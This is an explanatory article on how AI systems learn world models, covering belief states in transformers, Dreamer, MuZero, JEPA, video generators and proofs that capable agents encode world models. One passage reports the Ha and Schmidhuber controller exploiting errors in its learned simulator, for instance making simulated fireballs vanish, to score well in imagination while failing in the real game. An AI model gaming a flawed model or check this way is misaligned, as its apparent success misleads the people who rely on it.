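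*Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) uses ordinary-looking text instead of strings of letters. A language model wrote the text while the experimenter nudged its activations in one of eight unrelated directions. The active direction was the hidden state, which stayed the same with probability 0.95 at each token and otherwise moved to one of its two neighbours on a ring. Jerpelea then trained a smaller transformer from scratch on about 100 million tokens of this text. A linear readout of the smaller model's activations identified the hidden state 57.7% of the time, compared with 12.5% for guessing and 76.2% for an ideal observer who knew the ring and the writer's exact probabilities.

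The R² for the full belief was 0.49, most of it from recognising the state from the recent wording. A control network trained only on text where the state could jump to any of the other seven, never on the ring, reached 0.41 on the same documents. The difference of 0.08 is the best estimate of what learning the dynamics added. It was absent before a document's first change of state, as expected if it came from learning which state can follow which. Jerpelea also describes a follow-up by Shai and colleagues, in which a transformer trained on several sources at once kept a separate belief about each.

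Nobody knows the true hidden states of natural text, so Levinson (2026), in *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, had to search for belief states without known answers to check against. Levinson found 13 groups of features in Google's Gemma-2-9B that seemed to form triangles or tetrahedra. In five of them, position within the shape predicted the next token better than any single feature did, and none of three random control groups passed that test. Only one group, which seems to track whether a text is in the first, second or third person, also had support from interventions, and its steering score was not far above the best control's. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. There is good evidence that transformers form belief states when researchers supply the hidden variable, but very little yet that they do so for the hidden variables of ordinary language.

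### Why the process and not the examples

A network could also lower its training loss by memorising. For the source with states A and B, a table listing the right prediction after every possible history of 20 symbols would need more than a million entries. Three numbers (0.9, 0.8 and 0.3), the starting odds and the update rule are enough to compute the right prediction after a history of any length. A network with too few weights to store the table needs a shorter method, and a short description of the data often describes the process that generated it.

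Limited capacity can't be the whole explanation, because modern networks are often large enough to memorise their entire training set. Limited capacity also makes a complete model harder to represent. Shai and colleagues expect that for board games or natural language, the possible hidden states far outnumber the activations, so a network would have to compress its beliefs. Nobody knows what it would discard.

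The other part of the usual explanation is simplicity bias, the tendency of training to find simple functions among the many that fit the data. Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025), in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?*, prove that under certain conditions the simplest solution recovers the hidden variables. They describe the world with d hidden variables z₁, …, z_d, each equal to 1 or −1. The network observes data x = ψ(z), where ψ may be complicated but must be invertible, so that the data determine every hidden variable. The network must solve many tasks, each a function of x. It can solve each task directly, or first compute a shared representation Φ(x) and then apply a separate function gᵢ to it for each task.

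Zhang and colleagues measure simplicity by degree. Any function of such variables is a weighted sum of products,

f(z) = Σ_S c_S ∏_{i∈S} zᵢ

and its degree is the number of variables in the largest product that it needs. Reporting z₁ has degree 1. Reporting whether z₁ and z₂ match has degree 2, since it requires z₁z₂. The complexity of a solution with a shared representation is deg(Φ) + Σᵢ deg(gᵢ).

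For a single task, a shared representation never makes the solution simpler. With many tasks, it can, because the network pays for the representation once and uses it every time:

total saving ≥ Σᵢ (degree saved on task i) − d²

With ten hidden variables, the representation adds at most 100 degrees. If it removes two degrees from every task, it reduces the total once there are more than 50 tasks.

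If every task is equally likely, all invertible scramblings of the true variables are equally good on average, so we can't yet tell which representation the network will learn. The main theorem assumes that simpler tasks are more likely. For each task, one draws a number k between 1 and d, with every k possible, and then draws a task of degree at most k in the true variables. As the number of tasks goes to infinity, the solution of lowest total degree computes z₁, …, z_d, up to order and sign.

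Suppose, for example, that the network stored z₁ and the product z₁z₂ instead of z₁ and z₂. It would then have to multiply its two stored values to recover z₂, so reporting z₂ would rise from degree 1 to degree 2. Reporting z₁z₂ would become easier, but the theorem assumes that tasks that are simple in the true variables are more common, so the scrambled version would have a higher degree on average.

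The theorem depends heavily on that premise, because in effect it picks out the variables in which the tasks are simple. If what people write is simplest in terms of everyday objects, a language model should recover everyday objects, whether or not these are the basic parts of the world. That seems reasonable to expect of a language model, but it is a weaker conclusion than that the model recovers the true causes of the data.

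Several other premises are doubtful for real training:

- **The data determine the hidden variables.** Text rarely does this. Even the source with states A and B violates the premise, since both states can emit "x", so the theorem doesn't cover the case that belief states were introduced to handle. It also says nothing about how states change.
- **Every combination of the hidden variables can occur.** Real facts constrain one another. If one variable stood for "this square holds a black disc" and another for "this square holds a white disc", they could never both be true.
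- **All variables are binary.** Zhang and colleagues justify this by pointing out that computers store everything as bits. But a simple function of a position or a temperature can have a high degree in the bits that encode it.
- **There are infinitely many independent tasks, some of which directly ask for a hidden variable.** Zhang and colleagues regard next-token prediction as a large number of tasks, and they conjecture that many settings don't need the direct questions. Still, the tasks in a body of text are finite in number and far from independent.
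- **Training finds the solution of exactly the lowest degree.** Gradient descent minimises the loss, and its preference for simple functions is only a tendency.

The last premise also depends on the design of the network. Zhang and colleagues prove that a network can learn the wrong variables if the functions it can represent simply differ from those that make the tasks simple to express. In a small experiment, they trained transformers to predict the motion of thrown and colliding objects. Replacing half of the standard activation functions with linear or squaring ones reduced the errors for unfamiliar speeds and sizes, although both versions fitted the training data almost perfectly. The theorem therefore makes it plausible that a preference for simplicity leads towards world models, but it does not show that this happens in any network now in use.

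### Predicting what an action will do

A model of hidden states is most useful to an agent if it also predicts the results of actions. *From Word to World* (Li, Wang et al., 2025) tests whether language models can do this in five text-only environments. Three follow fixed rules: household tasks (ALFWorld), science experiments (SciWorld) and text adventures (TextWorld). The other two are open-ended: an online shop (WebShop) and a collection of software tools (StableToolBench). The model reads the interaction so far and the agent's latest action, then predicts the environment's reply and whether the task has succeeded. A prediction counts as correct only if it matches exactly.

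They compared general-purpose models given at most three examples with smaller models fine-tuned (trained further) on 40,000 to 160,000 recorded interactions per environment. The table shows the exact-match accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4.5, usually the best of the general-purpose models, and of the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B.

| Environment | Claude, no examples | Claude, three examples | Qwen, fine-tuned |
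|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | 64.7% | 77.0% | 99.9% |
| SciWorld | 56.8% | 73.1% | 98.6% |
| TextWorld | 17.7% | 49.1% | 70.6% |
| WebShop | 58.8% | 56.7% | 79.1% |
| StableToolBench | 0% | 0% | 48.9% |

The first two columns probably understate what general training on text had taught the model. Nobody can guess the exact wording of an environment's replies, so some of the gain from three examples must come from seeing the format. GPT-5 went from 13% to 49% on SciWorld, and three examples are unlikely to have taught it that much about science. Stronger general models have also appeared since. Even so, none of the seven prompted models got more than about two thirds of WebShop's replies right, and fine-tuning helped a much smaller model in every environment.

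The near-perfect scores came from ALFWorld and SciWorld, where the models received a full description of the starting state, including things that an agent would have to discover. In the other three environments, the models had to infer part of the state from the interaction, and their accuracy was lower. But these environments also differ in other ways. A TextWorld reply can be right in substance and still fail the exact match, and on StableToolBench, the fine-tuned model scored 79% on a looser measure based on shared words.

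Errors could also build up over a long interaction. Li, Wang and colleagues let agents act inside the fine-tuned model's simulation, replayed the same actions in the real environment, and divided the success rate by that of agents that had worked in the real environment from the start. The ratio was 96% for ALFWorld, 91% for SciWorld and 92% for TextWorld, but 67% for WebShop, where the model had to invent search results. When they supplied real search results at the start, the ratio for one agent, GPT-4o, rose from 56% to nearly 100%. The model could apparently simulate how the shop works much better than it could guess which products the shop sold.

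The simulation also remained reliable in ALFWorld when the layout or the type of room was new, which is evidence against simple memorisation. It was less reliable with agents that behaved differently from the one that produced the training data. In SciWorld, training on the behaviour of four agents instead of one raised the ratio for the weak agent GPT-4o-mini from 49% to 81%.

Fine-tuning of this kind is still self-supervised. Zhu points out that the same next-token objective applies to records of interaction, where predicting observations after actions trains a world model and predicting actions after observations trains a policy. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) scales up world-model training to more than ten million recorded interactions in seven domains, including terminals, web browsers and phones. The team reports that its model simulates these environments better than leading general-purpose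 models on the team's own benchmark, and that this training also improves agents' later performance on real tasks.

Whether prediction without labels is enough therefore depends heavily on the choice of data. General text seems to teach a language model a fair amount about what actions do, but precise predictions have so far required records of actions and their results. These tests also measure only behaviour. Li, Wang and colleagues write that their models maintain a coherent latent state, but they didn't look for one in the activations.

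## How world models are learned from video and from action

Many agents contain a component that engineers built to predict the world. Researchers don't need a probe to show that such an agent has a world model, because its designers decided where to put the model and what it would predict. Researchers still have to find out how much of the world the model covers and how accurate it is, which both depend largely on the loss. Engineers can score predictions against the images an agent sees, the rewards it receives, or the network's own encoding of the images, and this choice determines what the model can leave out.

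### Compressing the world and rolling it forward

In *World Models* (2018), David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber built agents for two simple video games from three separately trained parts. They first recorded 10,000 games of random play. A network called V learned to compress each frame into a short list of numbers, z (32 in a car-racing game), from which a decoder could redraw the frame. Its loss measured how much the redrawn frame differed from the original. A recurrent network called M then learned to predict the next z from the current z, the action and its own memory, h. M predicted a probability distribution because the games could continue in more than one way.

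In the racing game, only the controller, C, received information about the score; V and M did not. C computed a weighted sum of z and h using 867 weights, compared with about 4.8 million in V and M combined. With z alone, the car wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points. With h as well, it averaged 906, just above the 900 needed to solve the game. h gave the controller information about what was likely to happen next, although the controller didn't plan ahead.

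In the second game, the player dodges fireballs. Here M also learned to predict whether the player was about to die, so Ha and Schmidhuber could train the controller entirely inside M's predictions. When they moved it to the real game, the controller survived for about 1,100 time steps on average, well above the target of 750.

The controller could also exploit M's mistakes. In early runs, it found ways of moving that stopped the simulated monsters from firing or made fireballs vanish as they formed. When Ha and Schmidhuber made M almost deterministic, controllers survived for an average of 2,086 steps in the simulation but only 193 in the real game, slightly fewer than with random play. Adding randomness to M made its mistakes harder to exploit, and at the best setting the average in the real game rose to 1,092 steps. M had learned from random play, and training for reward pushed the controller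 towards unusual situations in which M was wrong.

#### The Dreamer agents

The Dreamer agents developed this design further. *Efficient World Models with Context-Aware Tokenization* (2024) credits DreamerV2 with being the first agent trained in imagination to outperform humans at Atari games. Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, describe the third version, whose world model repeats three steps:

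```
update the memory:        h_t = f(h_{t−1}, z_{t−1}, a_{t−1})
predict before looking:   ẑ_t ~ p(ẑ_t | h_t)
correct after looking:    z_t ~ q(z_t | h_t, x_t)
```

The memory h summarises the past, x is the new frame, and z is again a compressed description. Together, h and z form the model's latent state. Dreamer predicts and then corrects, following the same pattern as updating a belief about the hidden state of a hidden Markov model, but its training doesn't require the updates to match Bayes' rule.

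From h and z, other parts of the network redraw the frame and predict the reward and whether the game continues. The loss has three terms:

L = L_pred + L_dyn + 0.1 × L_rep

L_pred = −log p(frame) − log p(reward) − log p(continues)

L_dyn = max(1, KL(sg(q) ‖ p))

L_rep = max(1, KL(q ‖ sg(p)))

Here q is the distribution over z after seeing the frame, and p is the prediction before seeing it. The symbol sg (stop-gradient) marks a quantity that the training program treats as fixed. L_dyn therefore improves the prediction, while L_rep makes z easier to predict. If L_rep were too strong, z would become easy to predict because it contained no information. The decoder counteracts this because it needs information from z to redraw the frame, and the max operation disables both terms once the divergence falls below 1.

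To train the agent, the program starts from a remembered situation and runs the world model for 16 steps without new frames, using ẑ in place of z. An actor network chooses the actions. A critic network estimates the total reward, including reward after the last imagined step, and training makes the actor's more successful actions more likely. Short runs limit the build-up of errors. A model with an independent 99% chance of getting each step right would get all 16 right 85% of the time, but would get 1,000 in a row right only about once in 23,000 attempts.

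In the real game, DreamerV3's actor chooses each action directly from h and z, without first imagining possible futures. With a single configuration, DreamerV3 outperformed specialised methods across more than 150 tasks. It was also the first agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without human data or a hand-designed sequence of easier tasks.

Reconstruction rewards the model for keeping most of what is visible, but it doesn't weight details by their importance. A large patch of wallpaper can contribute more to the loss than a small fireball. Hafner and colleagues point out that complex 3D scenes contain a lot of detail that an agent doesn't need, whereas in some simpler games a single pixel can matter. In Ha and Schmidhuber's fireball game, the compressed frames didn't reliably preserve even the number of monsters.

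*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) introduces Dreamer 4, which learns only from recordings. Its world model is a transformer that predicts compressed video frames from earlier frames and from mouse and keyboard actions. The transformer first learned from 2,541 hours of people playing Minecraft, then learned to predict the players' actions and the rewards for 20 tasks. Finally, the agent practised inside the world model, without access to the real game.

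The part of the model that predicts video has no access to the agent's task, so the task can influence the predicted future only through the agent's actions. Without this restriction, the model might learn from the recordings that diamonds tend to appear when somebody is looking for them.

In 1,000 hour-long test games, Dreamer 4 made an iron pickaxe 29% of the time and obtained a diamond 0.7% of the time. It was the first agent to obtain a diamond after learning only from recordings, but it is still far from human performance, since experienced players need about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to get one. Hafner and colleagues also trained an agent to imitate the recorded players, starting from Google's vision-language model Gemma 3, and it made the pickaxe 11% of the time. Even before any practice in imagination, imitation worked better with Dreamer 4's representations than with Gemma's,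 so learning to predict video had produced representations that were useful for choosing actions.

### Predicting only what matters for reward

DeepMind's MuZero has no decoder and never tries to predict what the agent will see. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, built it from three functions:

```
encode the observations:   s⁰ = h(observations so far)
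imagine an action:         rᵏ, sᵏ = g(sᵏ⁻¹, aᵏ)
evaluate the result:       pᵏ, vᵏ = f(sᵏ)
```

In MuZero, h is an encoding function, not the memory it stands for in Dreamer. The function g takes an internal state and a possible action and predicts the reward and the next internal state. From each state, f produces a policy p, which is a score for how promising each next action is, and a value v, the expected future reward. MuZero uses these functions to search a tree of possible actions before it moves.

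For training, the program takes a stretch of real play, feeds the actions into g for five steps, and adds up the errors:

loss = Σₖ (reward error + value error + policy error) + penalty on large weights

The reward targets are the rewards the agent received. The policy targets come from MuZero's tree search. The value targets come from the final result in board games and, in Atari, from the next several rewards plus the search's estimate of later rewards. The loss doesn't compare sᵏ with the real position after k moves. Schrittwieser and colleagues stress that the internal state doesn't have to match the true state or contain enough information to reconstruct the observation.

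MuZero matched its predecessor AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, although AlphaZero had the rules built in. It also outperformed the best previous model-free agent in 42 of 57 Atari games. MuZero depends on rewards, so its success is poor evidence that prediction without labels is enough to build a world model, but it does show that a model can support excellent play without learning to predict observations.

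#### Value equivalence

Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, worked out what such a model must get right. Suppose v assigns a value to every state. The Bellman update for a policy π is the expected reward for the next step plus the discounted value of the state that follows:

T_π v(s) = E[r + γ v(s′)]

The discount γ, a number below 1, makes later rewards count for less. Two models are value equivalent for a set of policies and a set of value functions if they give the same update for every policy and function in those sets.

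Suppose an action leads to a red room half the time and a blue room otherwise, with no immediate reward, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. A simplified model always predicts the red room. If both rooms have a value of 10, the simplified model and an accurate one both give an update of 9, so a planner does equally well with either. If the blue room's value drops to 0, the correct update is 4.5, but the simplified model still gives 9.

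The more policies and value functions a model has to get right, the less it can leave out. Grimm and colleagues proved this for worlds with finitely many states and known rewards. With ten states and four actions, 360 independent numbers specify the transition probabilities. Getting the updates right for four independent policies and five independent value functions leaves at most 200 of these numbers undetermined. With ten independent value functions, only the true transition function fits. An agent with one narrow goal can therefore use a very incomplete model, but an agent that must evaluate many different goals and policies needs a much more complete one.

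#### How accurate MuZero's model is

*Proper Value Equivalence* (2021) uses this principle to interpret a variant of MuZero's loss. Training on such a loss might still fail to produce an equivalent model, so He, Moerland and colleagues tested the models that training produced in *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023). They trained 20 to 30 agents on each of three games: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, and the Atari game Breakout. They then compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions, starting from a state the agents had reached, with the total those actions earned in the real game.

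For the agent's usual behaviour, predictions were very accurate over short horizons and got worse as the horizon grew to the five or ten steps used in training. Errors were larger for sequences of actions that the agent rarely chose. In the pole and spacecraft games, models from early in training also misjudged the better policies that the agents learned later. That limits how much planning can improve an agent, because a search won't select a good policy if the model predicts a poor result for it.

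MuZero's search normally favours the actions that its policy network already considers promising. Jinke He and colleagues removed this guidance and estimated the outcomes of long action sequences using only the learned model. Planning then failed completely in the spacecraft game and Breakout. It partly worked in the pole game, but much less well than planning with the game's true rules. When they restored the guidance, planning improved on the policy network in the pole and spacecraft games but didn't beat it in Breakout.

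They conclude that the policy network keeps the search where the model is accurate. They suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by giving it a better representation of values and policies, similar to the planning-like computation reported in some model-free agents.

Schrittwieser and colleagues got a more favourable result in Go. They gave MuZero up to ten seconds per move, about a hundred times as long as in training, and it still matched a search that used the true rules. However, the policy and value networks fully guided the search, so the experiment mostly tested the model near good play. The two results are consistent if MuZero's model is accurate where a strong player is likely to go and unreliable elsewhere. He and colleagues also tested only three games, all with fixed rules and no randomness, and they warn against applying their results to other kinds of model.

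### Predicting the encoding instead of the image

LeCun's alternative to predicting pixels doesn't need rewards either. Many details of a video, such as the exact position of every leaf on a tree, are impossible to predict and useless to an agent. In a lecture at Brown University in April 2026, LeCun also pointed out that pixel predictions tend to be blurry. Suppose a ball is equally likely to roll left or right. The single image with the lowest expected squared error is the average of the two outcomes, which has a faint ball on each side. A generator can avoid the blur by sampling one possible outcome, but it still has to produce details the agent doesn't need, such as the leaves.

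A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, predicts an encoding of the missing part of an image or video. Assran, Bardes and colleagues (2025), in *V-JEPA 2*, describe a large version from Meta. Their training program hides patches of a video y to produce an incomplete version, x. An encoder E converts x into lists of numbers, and a predictor P uses these to predict the encodings of the hidden patches. A second encoder, which sees the whole video, supplies the correct answers:

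loss = ‖P(Δ, E_θ(x)) − sg(E_θ̄(y))‖₁

Δ marks the positions of the hidden patches, and the bars with the subscript 1 mean the sum of the absolute differences. The second encoder's weights, θ̄, are a moving average of the first encoder's, θ.

This objective has a useless solution with zero loss. If the encoders produce the same numbers for every video, the predictor only has to repeat them. Researchers call this representation collapse. A model that predicts pixels doesn't have this problem, because the pixels it has to match are fixed.

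V-JEPA 2 relies on the stop-gradient and the moving average to prevent collapse. Gradient descent can't directly adjust the targets to make them easier to predict, because the second encoder, which produces them, changes only by slowly following the first. The loss would still be zero if both encoders gave the same output for every input, so the method depends on training not reaching that solution.

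Another family of methods adds a loss term that penalizes constant encodings. LeCun's example, SIGReg, pushes the encodings of different inputs toward a Gaussian distribution with equal spread in every direction. This keeps the encodings from all being the same, but it doesn't ensure that they capture what an agent needs to know. A JEPA may still leave out a small object that is hard to predict, even when a robot's task depends on it.

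#### From watching video to moving a robot

Assran and colleagues trained V-JEPA 2 on more than a million hours of internet video. A classifier fitted to its encoder then recognised actions, such as moving an object, in 77.3% of clips from a standard test of motion. This video training included no data on which actions an agent had taken. To add that data, they froze the encoder and trained a new predictor, V-JEPA 2-AC, on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. The predictor learned to predict the encoding of the next frame from earlier frames, the robot's movements and the position of its gripper.

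To plan, the robot takes a picture of the goal and searches for actions whose predicted outcome has an encoding close to that of the goal. It repeats the search as it moves. Assran and colleagues tested the system on robot arms in two laboratories that had contributed no training data. It could grasp unfamiliar objects, pick them up and place them elsewhere without rewards or training for the specific task, although it needed pictures of intermediate goals.

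This supports a qualified version of the claim that prediction without labels is enough. Most of the learning came from passive video, but the model still needed some records of actions and their results. The tasks were also short and physically simple. The frozen encoder limits everything built on it. If the encoding doesn't distinguish a full cup from an empty one, the predictor can't learn that they behave differently when tipped over.

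#### Surprise at impossible events

Quentin Garrido and colleagues (2025), in *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, tested an earlier V-JEPA with a method from infant research, which relies on babies' tendency to look longer at events that violate their expectations. The researchers showed the network possible events and impossible ones, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, and measured how far its predictions were from the encoding of what came next. They treated a larger error as greater surprise.

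V-JEPA distinguished possible from impossible events in tests of several properties, including object permanence and shape constancy. Language models that accept video input and models that predict pixels performed much closer to chance. V-JEPA scored above chance even when trained on only one week of unique video. LeCun cites the study as evidence that the network has acquired some common sense.

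The comparison is good evidence that V-JEPA learned regularities without labels, and that the choice of what to predict matters. It is weaker evidence of a general physical model, because a network can detect that an object has vanished unexpectedly without being able to predict where a thrown object will land.

### Generating the next frames

LeCun argues that world models should not be video generators at all. Since he runs a company built on the alternative, he isn't a neutral judge, and generators have improved a great deal. Many of them learn by removing noise:

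noisy frame = (1 − τ) × noise + τ × clean frame

loss = ‖f(noisy frame, τ) − (clean frame − noise)‖²

The training program picks τ at random between 0 and 1, and the network f learns the direction from the noise to the clean frame. To generate a frame, a program starts with pure noise and repeatedly moves it in the predicted direction. Different starting noise can lead to different outcomes, so the ball rolls either left or right instead of appearing faintly in both places. Many generators work on compressed frames to save computation.

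To learn the effects of actions, a generator also needs a record of which actions occurred, and most internet video doesn't include one. Google DeepMind's first Genie, which Jake Bruce and colleagues introduced in 2024, inferred the actions from the video. One part of the network compared successive frames and summarised the change with one of eight codes. Another part predicted the next frame from the earlier frames and this code. The earlier frames already showed the scene, so the code was often most useful when it conveyed what the player had just done. A person could then choose codes and play inside the generated video. However, eight codes can't describe complex controls, and the method doesn't guarantee that they represent the player's actions rather than some other change.

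Hafner and colleagues trained Dreamer 4, which also generates compressed video, on 2,541 hours of Minecraft video but gave it the actions for only the first 100 hours. On two measures of how closely its predictions matched real video, it achieved 85% and 100% of the improvement that came from having all the actions.

They then supplied actions only for the game's ordinary landscape and withheld them for two regions that look very different. The model still achieved 76% and 80% of the improvement in those regions, so what it had learned about the controls carried over to places where it had no key presses to learn from. When the researchers also removed the video of those regions, the model predicted them poorly, so it still needed video to learn what they looked like.

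#### Do video generators learn physical laws?

A generator that produces realistic video may not have learned the physical laws behind it. In *How Far Is Video Generation from World Model*, Bingyi Kang and colleagues (2024) trained generators on simple simulated videos of objects moving and colliding under known laws. The generators did very well on tests that resembled the training data, and larger models and more data improved results on new combinations of familiar elements. But the generators failed when conditions such as speed fell outside the training range.

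Kang and colleagues concluded that the video generators imitated the closest training example instead of learning a general rule. When no example matched in every respect, they tended to match colour first, then size, speed and finally shape. This is evidence of a heuristic, since a ball's colour has no effect on its path. The generators were trained on simple artificial scenes, so the result doesn't show how current generators trained on far more varied video would behave.

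In *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (2025), Saman Motamed and colleagues filmed real physical events and had generators trained on ordinary video continue the clips. The generators, including OpenAI's Sora, showed very limited physical understanding, and how realistic their videos looked was unrelated to how well they predicted the outcome. Newer systems have since replaced these generators, so the scores are little guide to how well the best current ones would do, but higher scores alone wouldn't overturn the finding that realistic looks are a poor guide to accuracy.

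Interactive tests are harder to pass by imitation, because a player can choose an unusual sequence of actions. Hafner and colleagues had a person attempt 16 tasks, such as digging a pit, building a wall and riding a boat, inside several models of Minecraft. The person completed 14 tasks in Dreamer 4 and five in the large version of Oasis, another model. When the player placed a few blocks, Oasis often filled in a large structure that the player hadn't built. It had apparently learned what buildings look like better than it had learned that blocks appear only where a player puts them.

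Dreamer 4 made fewer of these mistakes, but items in the player's inventory sometimes became unclear or turned into other items. The model's context also covered only the last 9.6 seconds of video, so a player who built a wall and walked away for longer than that might return to find something else in its place.

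## Proofs that capable agents must encode a world model

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain conditions, even model-free agents must encode a model of their world. Unlike Dreamer and MuZero, these agents have no built-in predictive component, and Rodney Brooks thought that agents could do without one. Richens and colleagues summarise his 1991 essay "Intelligence without representation" as the view that the world is its own best model. An agent that can look at the world whenever it needs to doesn't have to store a description of it. For example, a robot that turns whenever it senses a wall can cross a room without a map. Richens and colleagues admit that the success of model-free agents at a wide range of tasks has largely supported Brooks.

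### The good regulator theorem

An older theorem, published by Roger Conant and Ross Ashby in 1970, seems to contradict Brooks outright. Their paper is called "Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system". A regulator is anything that keeps a quantity steady, as a thermostat does with temperature.

Conant and Ashby's proof establishes much less than their paper's title claims. According to Richens and colleagues, it shows that under several strong assumptions, a regulator that makes outcomes as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system in one fixed way. Conant and Ashby interpreted these responses as a model, even though the response could be the same for every state. For example, someone who puts up a tent at every picnic will keep the food dry in any weather, and on this interpretation the habit would be a model of the weather. *A "good regulator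 theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) points out that the original theorem covers only regulators that aren't "unnecessarily complex". It proves a new version that covers every good regulator, but the model that version guarantees may be trivial.

*The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) identifies a more rigorous counterpart in control theory, the internal model principle. Under suitable conditions, a controller that perfectly cancels a class of disturbances must contain a working copy of whatever generates them. To cancel a steady hum completely, for instance, a controller needs a part that oscillates at the same frequency. That part is a real model, but only of the disturbance, and the principle assumes perfect cancellation, which few agents achieve.

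### What Richens and colleagues prove

Richens and colleagues assume the agent is competent at many goals, rather than that it controls one quantity perfectly. Their environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions. The agent always sees the current state, the transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a) never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other.

A simple goal is to reach one of a set of states, perhaps while taking a particular action, either now, at the next step or eventually. Several simple goals can form a sequence that the agent must complete in order. The number of goals is the sequence's depth, n. A goal can also offer alternatives. In the paper's example, a maintenance robot must either repair a machine through a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault. Which alternative is better depends on how likely each is to succeed.

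The agent's policy involves no randomness. The agent has a failure rate of δ if, for every goal of depth n or less,

P(agent succeeds) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible policy succeeds)

With δ = 0.1, the agent must succeed at least 72% of the time on a goal that the best policy achieves 80% of the time. The definition places no conditions on how the agent works or how it learned.

Theorem 1 applies when n is greater than 1. It states that the policy alone determines an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

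|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Together, these estimates form an approximate transition function, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by a world model.

#### How a choice reveals a probability

In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals and watches where its choice switches. Suppose that pulling a lever lights a lamp with probability 0.3, and the observer wants to infer this number from the agent's behaviour. The agent must first press one of two buttons and then pull the lever ten times. With the left button, it succeeds if the lamp lights at most k times, and with the right button, it succeeds if the lamp lights more than k times.

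| k | Chance of success with left ("at most k") | Chance of success with right ("more than k") |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.149 | 0.851 |
| 2 | 0.383 | 0.617 |
| 3 | 0.650 | 0.350 |
| 4 | 0.850 | 0.150 |

An agent that always chooses the better alternative will press right when k is 2 and left when k is 3. The observer divides the k at which the choice switches, 3, by the number of pulls, 10, and estimates the probability as 0.3. This works because the best choice switches at the median number of successes, which is close to the true probability multiplied by the number of attempts. The observer can repeat the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state. With ten pulls, the goal has a depth of 21, because the button takes one step and each pull takes two (returning to the lever to pull it, then getting the required result).

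An imperfect agent may choose the worse alternative, but only when its chance of success is fairly close to the better one's. With δ = 0.4, it must be at least 60% of the better one's. When k is 2, it is 62%, so the agent could switch one step early and the observer would estimate 0.2. More pulls reduce this problem because the share of successes varies less.

Brooks's strategy of using the world as its own model also fails in this setup, because the agent has to commit itself before it sees what the lamp does.

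#### What the error bound guarantees

Suppose an agent has a failure rate of 0.1 on goals of depth up to 101, which is enough for 50 attempts. If the true probability is 0.5, the bound is

√( (2 × 0.5 × 0.5) / (100 × 0.9) ) ≈ 0.075

The estimate will therefore lie between about 0.425 and 0.575. If the true probability is 0.01, the error is at most about 0.015. This is smaller in absolute terms but larger than the probability itself, so an estimate of zero would be within the bound. Guaranteeing an error of at most 0.001, a tenth of that probability, would take goals of depth 22,001.

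Richens and colleagues accept this consequence, writing that an agent with a limited horizon or a nonzero failure rate may need only a sparse model that covers the more common transitions. A high failure rate matters less if the goals are long enough. An agent that achieved only a tenth of the best possible success rate at goal depth 901 would have the same error bound as the agent in the example.

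### Agents with only immediate goals

The first theorem gives no useful bound when n is 1, and Theorem 2 shows that no better proof could give one. Even if an agent is perfect at every goal it must achieve at the very next step, nobody can infer anything about the size of any transition probability from its policy.

Suppose the agent presses the left button whenever someone asks for a red light. The left button might turn the light red 90% of the time or 2% of the time. The observer learns only that the right button is no better, and both buttons might do the same thing. Even if the observer knew the left button was better, they couldn't tell from the choice by how much.

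This is consistent with the earlier finding that predicting one token at a time can produce a detailed model. A language model's loss depends on the probabilities it assigns, whereas an agent with immediate goals outputs only an action. The agent's choices are more informative when its goals are longer, because an observer can then use those choices to compare the probabilities of many different combinations of events.

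### Testing the algorithm on imperfect agents

Theorem 1 assumes that the agent does reasonably well on every goal up to depth n. Richens and colleagues also tested agents that failed completely at some goals. For these agents, δ was 1, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them.

The researchers generated a random world with 20 states and 5 actions, in which each action had at most five possible outcomes in each state. They trained ten agents at each amount of experience, from 500 to 10,000 steps of random behaviour. They then used a simplified version of the extraction algorithm that needed only the agents' choices. At a maximum depth of 50, its average error fell from 0.157 for the agents with the least experience to 0.034 for those with the most.

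Agents that could handle longer goals had more accurate models. The error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, where n was the greatest goal depth at which an agent's average failure rate stayed within 4%. Beyond a certain point, giving the same agents longer goals made little difference to the error. For the most experienced agents, it was still 0.031 at depth 600, so most of the remaining error probably came from the agents' own mistakes about the world.

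However, the agents in this experiment were model-based. The experiment is good evidence that the algorithm can recover a model that researchers have built in, even when the agent fails at some goals. It doesn't test whether a model-free agent would become competent enough for the algorithm to work.

### Adapting to a changed world

Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, had already proved a related result about agents that must cope with changes in their environment. They describe the world as variables connected by cause and effect. An intervention changes a variable from outside, as when someone moves a barometer's needle by hand. The agent makes a single decision, and the observer knows how much the agent values each outcome.

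They prove that, for almost all problems of this kind, an agent's optimal decisions under every mixture of simple interventions determine a causal model, including the probabilities of all the variables that affect the outcome's value and the causal links between them. The exceptions are finely tuned cases, such as when a variable changes how much the outcome varies but never its average value.

As before, the observer looks for the point where the agent's choice switches. Suppose carrying an umbrella is worthwhile only if the chance of rain is above 0.2. The observer tells the agent that an outside force will not affect the weather with probability q and will otherwise keep it dry. The chance of rain is then q times the natural chance. If the agent starts carrying an umbrella once q rises above 0.5, the natural chance of rain must be 0.4.

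If the decisions are only nearly optimal, the observer can still recover an approximate model, although it may miss weak causal links. When regret (the value an agent loses by not choosing optimally) is small, the model's errors grow in proportion to the regret. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximate causal model is enough to make nearly optimal decisions under such interventions.

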